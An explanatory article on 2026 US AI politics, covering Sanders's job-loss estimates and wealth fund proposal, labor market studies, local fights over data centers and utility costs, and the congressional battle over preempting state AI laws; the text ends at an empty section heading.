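The staff started with O*NET, a government database with detailed task lists for 774 occupations, 15,638 tasks in all. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate whether AI or other machines could do each task within ten years: not at all, with a human in the loop, partially or fully. The staff turned the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as supplemental ones. They treated the score as the percentage of workers who would lose their jobs and multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation in 2023.

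The model's figure for registered nurses, for example, was 40%. There are about 3.3 million of them, so 1.3 million nursing jobs were counted as replaced. The figures were 47% for truck drivers, 64% for accountants and 89% for fast food and counter workers. In total, the jobs counted as replaced make up nearly two-thirds of all the jobs in the government's count.

The weakest step in the staff's calculation is the one from tasks to jobs. Even if GPT-4.1's ratings were right for every task, a hospital whose nurses spent less time on paperwork could have them look after more patients. Something similar happened with bank tellers, whose numbers grew for decades after cash machines arrived, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The calculation also leaves out what the machines would cost and any new jobs they might create. And GPT-4.1's ratings aren't based on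 any special knowledge of 2035, so they are closer to a single opinion than to a measurement.

The staff wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called the result "one potential future". But Sanders said he was afraid the figure "may be an underestimate", according to Common Dreams' *As big tech oligarchs wage war on workers* (2025).

Sanders's wording at the assembly is easier to defend, because "tens of millions" could mean as little as about a fifth of the staff's total. It also has some support from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In a labor force of about 170 million, that would be 17 to 34 million unemployed people, compared with about 7 million at the time. But this was an executive's forecast, not the result of a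 study, and it is slightly odd for Sanders to rely on it when he trusts the same executives so little on safety.

A week after the assembly, Anthropic set out three levels of disruption. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes a possible loss on that scale over four years. The number of jobs lost would depend heavily on what counts as white-collar. A narrow count covers around 32 million jobs in office industries and gives about 6 million losses, while a broad count that includes sales and clerical work in every industry gives about 20 million.

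### Acemoglu's much lower estimate

Daron Acemoglu, who attended the assembly and shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, had reached a far smaller number. His 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* used the same earlier research on tasks that Sanders's staff later built on. Acemoglu added a step that the staff left out, which was to ask how often a company would save money by using AI. He took about 20% of the economy's tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that automating 23% of those would pay within ten years:

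0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046

So AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks. Applying the staff's conversion from tasks to jobs, which Acemoglu did not make, would give around 7 million jobs instead of 97 million.

The 23% in his estimate is out of date. It came from research on computer vision, software that interprets images, and was based on costs at the time. AI has since become much more capable. If automating 80% of the exposed tasks made financial sense, his estimate would rise to about 16%, and more tasks are probably exposed now too. His method is still better than the staff's, because anyone can see which number to replace when better evidence appears.

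Acemoglu does worry about automation. The staff cited his work with the economist Pascual Restrepo, which attributed 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to falling relative pay for groups who did routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. That research concerns earlier machines and software, but it suggests looking at wages as well as job losses, as does some of the evidence from 2026.

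### The labor market in 2026

The most widely reported study of the autumn came from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and RAISE US, an organisation that helps workers prepare for AI. They compared white-collar employment with its trend from 2005 to 2019 and found about 31.9 million jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million the trend predicted (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the gap to employers not hiring people, rather than to layoffs.

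The comparison shows a change but doesn't establish its cause. Companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply at about the time ChatGPT came out, so the researchers cautioned that AI might not explain the whole gap. In February, Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) had already named overhiring as one cause. RAISE US launched with help from Anthropic and OpenAI's foundation, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). That could bias the result in either direction, since an AI company might want its product to look powerful or harmless.

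The report's figures on job postings come closer to isolating AI's effect because they compare industries. In industries where companies use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This fits Sanders's claim that AI makes it harder for young people to get started, although the effect is small. If 20 in every 100 postings were normally for beginners, this drop would leave between 18 and 19.5. But the industries that use AI most may also be the ones that overhired.

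*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) used a stronger design. Edlich and Slok, who work for the large asset manager Apollo, measured exposure to AI with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. Using data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, they compared the change in heavily exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release with the change in the others. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that hit all occupations equally, such as a general slowdown.

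Edlich and Slok found no detectable effect on employment. But real wage growth in the occupations exposed to AI fell by 6.7%, and by 24.3% among service workers, while the effect on the highest earners was not significant. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, and concluded that companies were taking the gains from AI through lower pay rather than staff cuts.

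That would support Sanders's argument about who benefits more than his argument about disappearing professions. Another possible explanation is that low-paid workers got unusually large raises during the labor shortages of 2021 and 2022, and those raises were bound to shrink afterwards. The method can't remove that effect if low-paid occupations with high AI use had larger raises than other low-paid occupations. The data also stop in 2025, before the more capable AI agents of 2026.

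Forecasts from 2026 still disagree widely. In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 11 million workers, and possibly as many as 16 million, may need to move to new occupations, but they thought the economy could still create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. Sanders's staff had quoted a more alarming McKinsey figure from 2023, that technology could automate activities taking up 60% to 70% of employees' time. The two figures are compatible because the 2023 figure describes the work machines could do, while the 2026 figure estimates how many people would have to change occupation.

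The reassuring part of the McKinsey forecast depends on workers being able to change jobs. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the lowest-paid 40% of jobs, and only about one worker in seven could switch with little or no retraining. Around 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. HR Dive reported that Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, also modelled a much worse outcome, in which AI replaces tasks and unemployment in the information sector reaches 21.2% by 2032.

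Sanders's prediction is therefore possible, but labor market data did not support it by late 2026. His staff's total implies an average of nearly 10 million lost jobs a year. Even if AI caused the entire white-collar gap, that gap is 1.5 million jobs after more than three years. Losses could still accelerate suddenly, particularly if companies are only now learning how to use the newest systems.

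### Half the stock

The staff's 2025 remedies were mostly older labor policies: a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, stronger unions, a "robot tax" on large corporations, and workers electing at least 45% of corporate board members. In June 2026 Sanders went further and proposed that the public own half of the big AI companies.

The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock. A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned investment fund. In his New York Times op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders explained that he wanted stock because it is "far more valuable" than profits. Stock also comes with voting rights. More broadly, he argues that AI companies built their systems from the knowledge and creative work of tens of millions of people, who deserve a share of the proceeds.

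The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales, including new ones as they reached that size, according to Newsday. The definition of an AI business includes data centers and computing infrastructure, as Thomson Reuters noted, and advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business, so that the public got half of the AI part only. That might be very hard for a company such as Google, which has put AI into its search engine.

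Companies would pay by issuing new shares. American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the plan, notes that the bill would override company bylaws and the usual votes by directors or shareholders. The bill would also ignore shares that a company had bought back, presumably so that companies couldn't reduce what they owe by buying back stock first.

A company worth $800 billion with a billion shares would have to issue another billion to give the fund a half stake. It would get no money for the new shares, so if investors didn't change their view of the business, the same $800 billion would be divided among twice as many shares.

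| | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Price of one share | $800 | $400 |
| A founder's 100 million shares | 10%, worth $80 billion | 5%, worth $40 billion |
| The public's shares | None | 50%, worth $400 billion |

A 5% annual dividend on the public's shares would bring in $20 billion, or about $59 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. Sanders's office expects the whole fund to be worth $7 trillion. A 5% dividend on that amount would be $350 billion a year, which is the basis for the office's promise of "more than $1,000" per person. Later income could go to health care, education and housing, according to the office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

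An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In his op-ed, Sanders also wanted the government to have equal representation on each company's board. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision but couldn't pass one on its own.

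### Objections to the fund

The promised dividend looks too high. The private owners hold the other half of the shares and would be entitled to the same payment, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. That is more than all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in dividends in 2024. Fast-growing companies usually pay little or nothing because they spend the money on growth. The fund could sell shares to cover the difference, but it would gradually lose its voting power, which was half the reason for creating it.

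Sanders's office also says that if AI companies lost value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government." This is true only in the sense that the government wouldn't have paid for the shares. If the company in the example fell to $400 billion, the public's stake would fall from $400 billion to $200 billion, and the checks that families had come to rely on would shrink.

Economists usually worry most about the effect on investment. A true one-time tax on existing wealth does little harm to future effort, because nobody can avoid it by working less. But this tax would also apply to each new company that grew large enough, so investors in a start-up would expect to lose half their stake if it did well. The sales threshold makes this worse, because the owners of a $5 billion company with $199 million in AI sales would lose $2.5 billion if those sales rose slightly. Congress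 could fix the threshold problem by phasing the tax in as sales rise.

Sanders's supporters can reply that oil companies still drill in Norway, which takes 78% of their profits. But Norway also lets them deduct their investment costs, so the state shares the cost of failures as well as the gains. Sanders compares his plan with Norway's fund, now worth $2.3 trillion, and with Alaska's, which has paid residents $1,000 to $2,000 a year, as Tom's Hardware reported. Both funds grew out of oil revenue, but Norway's is spread across thousands of foreign companies, while Sanders's would start with all its holdings in one domestic industry.

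The owners would probably sue. The Constitution forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation and restricts some federal taxes on property. Calling the transfer a tax might help the government answer the claim that it owes compensation, but it might also strengthen the claim that the tax is unconstitutional.

Some critics share Bernie Sanders's aims. Nathan E. Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who write about technology and democracy, agree with him that concentrated power is AI's most urgent risk. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that there are better ways to reach his goals than a wealth fund, though they don't oppose one outright. Both have long favored public AI, meaning models that public institutions build and run. The public would control these models completely, and its income would not depend on how well OpenAI does.

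This dependence could become a problem for Sanders. His September bill would pause advanced AI and probably outlaw the best current models. That would wipe out much of the value behind the $1,000 checks, and voters who received them might turn against a pause. Sanders hoped the commission's votes would let the public "slow it down", but owners rarely vote for measures that reduce their own wealth.

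Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, objects to relying on cash at all. Irwin and Brown reported that he wants the government to spend the revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that workers who can choose between several offers can demand better pay and conditions. A $1,000 check is less than 2% of a typical full-time worker's yearly earnings, so Sperling is surely right that it couldn't replace a job. Sanders could answer that his fund might pay for such jobs too, since its income can go to education and health care.

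### Trump, Altman and government stakes

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though the general idea of sharing AI profits had supporters inside the industry. OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund of its own. Both Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has met Sanders, were interested in giving the public a stake. Elon Musk preferred a "universal high income" through federal checks. Sanders was asking AI companies to share control as well as money, which is much harder for them to accept than sharing money alone.

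Trump had already made government ownership more respectable on the right. In August 2025 his administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants that Congress had mostly set aside under Biden, and Sanders supported the deal. Unlike in Sanders's plan, Intel got money for its shares and the government agreed not to take a board seat.

### Bannon's economic demands

Bannon's fears about jobs are close to Sanders's. In the May 2025 Axios article that carried Amodei's warning, Bannon said AI would "eviscerate" entry-level administrative, managerial and technology jobs for people under 30. The figures on job postings give him some support, but the change so far is much too small to justify the word "eviscerate". He also wants to end the H-1B visas that let companies bring in skilled foreign workers, which Sanders too has criticised as a source of cheap labor.

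Both men also object to the public carrying the companies' risk. The government could respond by refusing to cover the companies' losses, as Bannon wants, or by taking a share of their gains, as Sanders's fund would. In the remarks that reporters quoted, Bannon did not ask for the public to receive shares. In 2017, The Intercept reported that he wanted the government to regulate Facebook and Google like public utilities, which would limit what the owners could do but let them keep their stock.

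Bannon would have good reason to hesitate over the fund even if he liked the idea of taking half of Sam Altman's company. A government with $7 trillion in AI stock and voters expecting yearly checks would find it very hard to let a big AI company fail. Public shares make more sense as a condition of a rescue. When the government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80% of the company and eventually made a profit, so the taxpayers who had carried the risk also shared in the gains.

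## Data centers

Sanders and Bannon both complain that the public bears the AI companies' risks. Most people can't check this in OpenAI's accounts, but people who live near a new data center can see what happens to their electricity bills and water. A data center is also the one part of the AI industry that a town can turn down. The company usually needs land, a permit and a connection to the grid, and the council members who vote on the permit live nearby.

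People who have never thought about superintelligence turn up to oppose data centers. About 70% of Americans oppose building one in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited in *House votes to curb AI data center costs* (Santaliz, 2026).

### What worries the neighbors

The biggest worry is electricity. A data center that draws 100 megawatts uses about as much as 80,000 homes, and some planned centers are far larger. The Stratos Project in Box Elder County, Utah, would put about 60 buildings on 40,000 acres, nearly three times the area of Manhattan. At full capacity it would draw about 9 gigawatts, twice what the state uses now, according to Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*.

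Companies have proposed more than 30 large data centers in New York. Together they would need over 11,900 megawatts, nearly double the demand of all the state's households, according to *The NY Fights AI Data Centers Tour*, a campaign page from the office of State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who wants stricter rules. Companies often apply in several places and build in one, so the actual demand will probably be much lower.

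Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water, which can strain the supply in a dry county. Systems that recirculate the same liquid use far less water but often more electricity, so a company that addresses one complaint may worsen another. The cooling fans also make a constant noise. According to Gonzalez's page, people near existing data centers have also had undrinkable water. This charge is much more serious, and it is harder to prove because well water can become undrinkable for many reasons.

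Tax breaks for data centers anger even people who live too far away to hear the noise. Many states charge no sales tax on servers. A 6% tax on $1 billion of equipment would bring in $60 million, and a company may replace the equipment every five or six years. But states compete for data centers, so a state that ended its exemption alone might lose some of them.

### How the cost reaches a household bill

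Regulators let a utility charge its customers for the power plants and lines it builds, plus a profit. Suppose a utility has $600 million a year of these fixed costs and sells 15 million megawatt-hours, so each megawatt-hour carries $40 of them. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year pays $400. (It also pays for fuel, which this example leaves out.)

A 600-megawatt data center then asks for power. It runs almost all the time and uses about 5 million megawatt-hours a year. To supply it, the utility spends $2.5 billion on a new plant and lines, which adds roughly $300 million a year in repayments, interest and profit. If everyone pays the same rate, the new rate is:

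($600 million + $300 million) ÷ (15 million + 5 million) = $45 per megawatt-hour

The household now pays $450 a year, $50 more than before, although it uses no more electricity. The bill rises because the new supply costs $60 for each megawatt-hour the data center uses, while the old supply cost $40. Other arrangements give very different results.

| What happens | Household's share of fixed costs | Change |
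|---|---|---|
| The utility builds, and everyone pays the same rate | $450 | +$50 |
| The data center pays for all the new supply | $400 | None |
| The data center pays for the new supply, plus $50 million a year toward the existing grid | $367 | −$33 |
| The utility has spare capacity and builds nothing | $300 | −$100 |
| The utility builds, but the data center never opens | $600 | +$200 |

A data center can lower its neighbors' electricity bills, as the companies correctly point out. The worst result comes when a utility builds for a data center that never opens. A power plant lasts for decades, but an AI company can change its plans in a year, and without a guarantee the utility's other customers have to pay for what it built. This is very close to what Bannon meant by socialising the risk.

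Households can pay more for electricity even if a data center pays for its own power plant and power lines. In much of the country, utilities buy power in regional markets, where extra demand raises the price for everyone. In the market from New Jersey to Illinois, the price of keeping power plants available rose about ninefold in a single auction in 2024, partly because planners expected more data centers.

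### Sanders's national moratorium

On March 25, 2026, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop data center construction nationwide. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

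The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI chips. Companies would have to halt projects already under way. They also couldn't upgrade existing sites, which might stop them from installing new chips there.

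Building could resume only after Congress had passed laws that expressly ended the moratorium and also:

- made companies get federal approval for AI products before release;
- prevented AI from displacing workers and shared the companies' wealth with the public;
- kept new data centers from raising consumers' bills or harming the environment;
- let affected communities approve or reject each project;
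- denied the projects government subsidies and required union jobs.

Product approval and wealth sharing have little to do with electricity or water. The bill's findings mostly quote executives and scientists on lost jobs and human extinction. Only one describes a particular data center, which Mark Zuckerberg is building in Louisiana. Sanders was using data centers as leverage over the whole industry. He wanted "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", according to his Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

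Data center construction is a sensible target for a moratorium, because an inspector can see a construction site much more easily than a training run. But companies could keep training models in their existing data centers, so the moratorium would slow them down gradually. One Congress also can't bind the next, so a later Congress could end the moratorium with a one-line law that met none of its conditions.

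The bill's export section also bears on Sanders's dispute with Bannon about China. It would ban exports of chips and other AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, since companies could otherwise build the same data centers abroad. Hardly any country has such laws, so the ban would cover China and most American allies. On chips, Sanders's March bill therefore went further than the quarantine Bannon demanded in September. The ban is hard to reconcile with the treaty Sanders wanted by then, unless he meant to offer China chips in return for similar laws.

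### Bannon, Kremer and the bus tour

Bannon used his program to support local campaigns against data centers. StationLM's *Episode 5289* (2026), a transcript of *War Room* from April 10, includes a segment on a fight in Central Florida against a data center with 4.4 million square feet (about 100 acres) of floor space. Customers of Duke Energy, the local utility, were already angry about rising prices. Bannon called AI "a bomb with the fuse lit" and promised to name politicians who took money from the industry's political committees.

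Amy Kremer was a guest on the same episode. She leads Humans First with Joe Allen, Bannon's former technology correspondent. Kremer was an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative movement that began in 2009 out of anger at bailouts and government spending. She told Axios that the same gap between elites and ordinary conservatives had opened over data centers (*Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, 2026).

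Kremer is also a member of the Republican National Committee, which made her campaign awkward for the party. On August 31, Trump wrote that communities that reject data centers would be "backwards and poor". Talcott (2026) reported in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* that her bus was about to tour states with close midterm races. It stopped in Lincoln, Illinois, in late September and reached Brigham City, near the Stratos site, on September 30. According to KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City*, Kylie Kremer of Humans First posed there with a cardboard cutout of Kevin O'Leary, the main force behind the Stratos project.

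The group's first big effort had been a national day of protest on July 18. In June it had 13 rallies planned. *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (Volcovici and Baertlein, 2026) reports that by that day opponents of data centers had planned at least 125, in the first coordinated national effort of its kind. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* gives the final count.

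Some of those protests were tiny. A writer for the Lexington Institute, a think tank, counted at most 15 people in Charles Town, West Virginia, in *On the Ground at the "National" Day of Protests Against Data Centers*. If every protest had been that small, about 2,000 people would have taken part nationwide. The writer also doubted that Humans First was conservative, because one protester chanted "No GOP data centers" and another wore a Democratic candidate's T-shirt. A simpler explanation is that Democrats joined a conservative group's protest because they disliked data centers too.

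Humans First's website, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, calls the group "pro-innovation" and rejects a national moratorium on data centers, despite the name of the "Data Center Revolt" tour. The group objects to secrecy, especially when companies use shell companies and nondisclosure agreements to keep residents from knowing who is building what.

Humans First therefore disagrees with Bannon, who had backed the moratorium, but agrees with Sanders's condition that communities should be able to reject data centers. Anyone who mainly wants local consent has a good reason to oppose a national moratorium, because it would also block data centers in towns that want them.

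### Three fights and what came of them

Residents of Kenilworth, New Jersey, a town of about 8,500 people, protested against a $1.8 billion data center. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* quotes Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the protest after seeing an ad on Facebook. She had learned from a journalist only that day that Kremer had helped organise the January 6 rally. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she said.

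Dozens of people came, but the local council approved the project, according to Spitfire News. The outlet had reported in March that Republicans were quietly running Humans First while it rallied New York leftists, and raised the concern that the movement could end up helping conservatives. That concern is reasonable for a progressive, but Spaziani's attitude is probably common in local fights, where people mostly care about the building, not who else opposes it.

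Opponents in Florida have made more progress. At least 20 counties and municipalities there have passed or discussed a moratorium, and state law now regulates how data centers use energy and water, according to the Office of Rep. Castor's *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026). The count somewhat overstates that progress because it includes places that only discussed a moratorium. Still, Kathy Castor, a Democratic congresswoman from the Tampa area, praised the Republican-run state for limiting an industry that Bannon's program had also been fighting there, though the two were probably not working together.

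New York lawmakers passed a statewide data center moratorium in June 2026. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) presented it as part of a movement that was winning in both Democratic and Republican areas. The article appeared on Waging Nonviolence, an activist website with an incentive to be optimistic about such movements. In late August, Gonzalez visited more than a dozen sites to press Governor Kathy Hochul to sign another bill, which would charge data centers separate rates for water and energy and require public participation, renewable energy and labor standards.

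A company that one town turns away can try another, so local victories mostly change where data centers are built. These victories slow AI only if enough places refuse, or if the delays cost companies more than they can recover by moving.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

On September 16, the day after the assembly, the House voted on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill from Castor and the Colorado Republican Gabe Evans. The bill would write into law the principles of a pledge that Trump had promoted. In that pledge, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI promised to cover their own data centers' energy costs, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie, Chairman Latta, and Rep. Evans on the Introduction*.

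The bill sets out a standard for data centers with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more at one site. In the committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), it has two main parts:

- The data center's rates must recover the "full, incremental cost" of any power plant, transmission line or local upgrade needed to serve it, even if it later cancels its contract.
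- Before the utility builds anything, the data center must provide money or a financial guarantee.

The standard would keep the example household's share at $400 with the data center running, and the guarantee would prevent the jump to $600. But the standard would not help with higher prices in regional markets, and it applies only to contracts that companies request or sign after the bill becomes law.

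The bill's great weakness is that it would not require any state to adopt its rule. State regulators would have to start considering the rule within a year and decide within two, but they could reject it. States that had already considered or voted on a similar rule could skip this process. Virginia already makes data centers pay 85% of the cost of new transmission and distribution capacity, Castor said, and Ohio has its own rules. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already happening, according to *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026).

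The committee had approved the bill 52–0 in July, and the full House passed it 417–3. Portuondo and Davidson (2026), in *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*, reported that all three opponents were progressive Democrats and that Republicans in tight races had pushed their leaders to hold the vote. The lopsided vote suggests that the bill required little of anyone. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, supported it but called it "imperfect".

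The bill met much more resistance in the Senate. On September 17 Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican facing a difficult election, asked the chamber to pass it without a recorded vote, but another senator objected, which blocked the request. On September 30 senators voted 57–43 to take up the bill, three votes short of the 60 needed. The only Democrats who voted yes were Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock.

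Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless", according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). John Thune, the Republican leader, accused Democrats of blocking it to deny his party a win before the election. They may both have been right, since Republicans took up a weak bill at the request of a senator who was behind in his race, and Democrats blocked a bill that nearly all their House colleagues had supported.

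The Democrats preferred a mandatory rule. Their GRID Savings Act would make a large data center pay the full cost of any grid upgrades it needs, as KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs* explained. That would protect households in every state, including states whose regulators are close to the utilities. But states have traditionally set household electricity rates, so a mandatory federal rule would take over part of their job. The weaker bill will lapse in early January unless the Senate passes it first.

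### The industry's case

Trump promised towns that accept data centers "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place." The claim about taxes has some support. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centers than almost anywhere in the world, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax from them and has cut homeowners' property tax rate. Other towns may do worse, particularly if they give large tax breaks to a company that would have come anyway.

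The claim that data centers create jobs is weaker. A large project may employ more than a thousand builders for a year or two, but once it opens it may need only one or two hundred permanent workers. Those jobs can still matter in a small rural county, but they are few for 100 acres of floor space, and Sanders would add that the computers inside may replace office workers elsewhere.

Josh Levi, who heads the Data Center Coalition, the industry's lobbying group, said its members want to "strengthen, not strain" the places where they operate. The companies that signed Trump's pledge have accepted that they should pay for their own power. Some also build their own generators, which keeps the cost off other customers' bills but can put a gas plant and its fumes near people's homes.

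The industry's best argument is that singling out data centers is unfair. A steelworks that needs a new power plant costs its neighbors just as much. Data center companies had asked for the same treatment as other large users. The Ratepayer Protection Act originally covered any project that needed 100 megawatts, but the committee narrowed it to data centers, as E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* reported. Congress could have met the industry's objection by keeping the broader wording.

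The companies could also do more to win over local residents by signing long contracts and guaranteeing the cost of the plants that utilities build for them. If they believe what they tell investors, that demand for AI will keep growing for many years, they should expect this to be fairly cheap.

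## The fight over state AI laws

The left and right had already beaten the AI industry together more than a year before the assembly. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Bannon and his allies had campaigned against the proposal, and Sanders voted to remove it.

The dispute was about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. When Congress overrides state rules, it usually replaces them with federal ones, as it largely has for airline safety. The 2025 proposal would have overridden state AI rules without replacing them.

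### A ten-year bar in a budget bill

The House approved the bar in May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax cuts and spending. The bill passed 215–214, so one switched vote would have defeated it. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, then one of Trump's closest allies, said afterwards that she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted no if she had.

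Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Byrd Rule requires every provision in such a bill to affect federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws affects neither. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, he tied it to $500 million in new funding for BEAD, a federal program that pays for internet access in places without it. A state that wanted a share would have to leave its AI laws unenforced for ten years.

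Shared equally, $500 million is only $10 million a state, which California could easily have turned down. But BEAD already had $42.45 billion, and some Republican senators worried that the bar would put those popular grants at risk too, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). They also thought their own states had useful AI laws. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) noted that the bar could have halted enforcement of Tennessee's laws on deepfakes and AI in education. Nearly 100 state AI laws were in force, and legislatures were considering nearly 1,000 more.

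White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios wanted the bar on state AI laws, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called it the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta.

### The campaign against it

Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators about what he described as an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists." The word "amnesty" suited Bannon's audience, which had spent years fighting amnesty for illegal immigrants. Davis also texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral, according to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*.

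Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the moratorium's opponents. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors. The AFL-CIO and the child-safety group Common Sense Media also opposed the moratorium.

The moratorium's opponents had different reasons. The dissenting Republicans talked about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, defended state consumer protection laws. A governor who wanted Arkansas to keep its power to regulate AI and a union that wanted strict rules on automation could both oppose the moratorium without discussing how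 the state should use that power.

### Blackburn's compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who later spoke at the assembly, nearly saved the bar on state AI laws. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten it from ten years to five and to exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses, Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The second exemption mattered to Nashville's musicians, whose voices Tennessee had protected from AI imitation in 2024. But the exemptions did not cover laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so companies could have challenged nearly any law that cost them much.

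Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. That night Bannon told The Wall Street Journal that you "can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade", though by then the deal was for five years. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell on an amendment to remove the bar altogether.

Blackburn wanted Congress to pass federal rules before preempting state laws, but Cruz had offered only preemption. Until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, she said, "we can't block states from standing in the gap", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*.

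The final count makes the opposition look more united than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, so the 47 senators on the Democratic side needed four Republicans for a majority. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already rebelled, Blackburn became the fourth, and Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment. Cruz, by then certain to lose, also voted for removal, as Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) noted. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the bar. Perhaps half a dozen Republicans decided the matter, and most of the others went along once the outcome was clear.

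### The second attempt and Trump's order

The proposal to bar state AI laws came back within five months. In November 2025, House Republican leaders, with White House support, looked for a way to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The same people objected. One opponent described them to NBC News as "a coalition of almost everyone against a few extreme tech billionaires" (*From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*). The leaders dropped the effort in early December.

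Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and deny certain broadband money to states that had them. Trump used the order to weaken the rules on AI companies, though Bannon would later ask him to take executive action against those companies.

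Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). He is right, since preemption requires a federal statute or a regulation that a statute permits. But Trump could still sue the states and withhold money from them.

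The 2025 campaign influenced the order. In it, Trump asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would not override state laws on child safety. That exemption did not extend to the lawsuits or the broadband money.

### The broadband money

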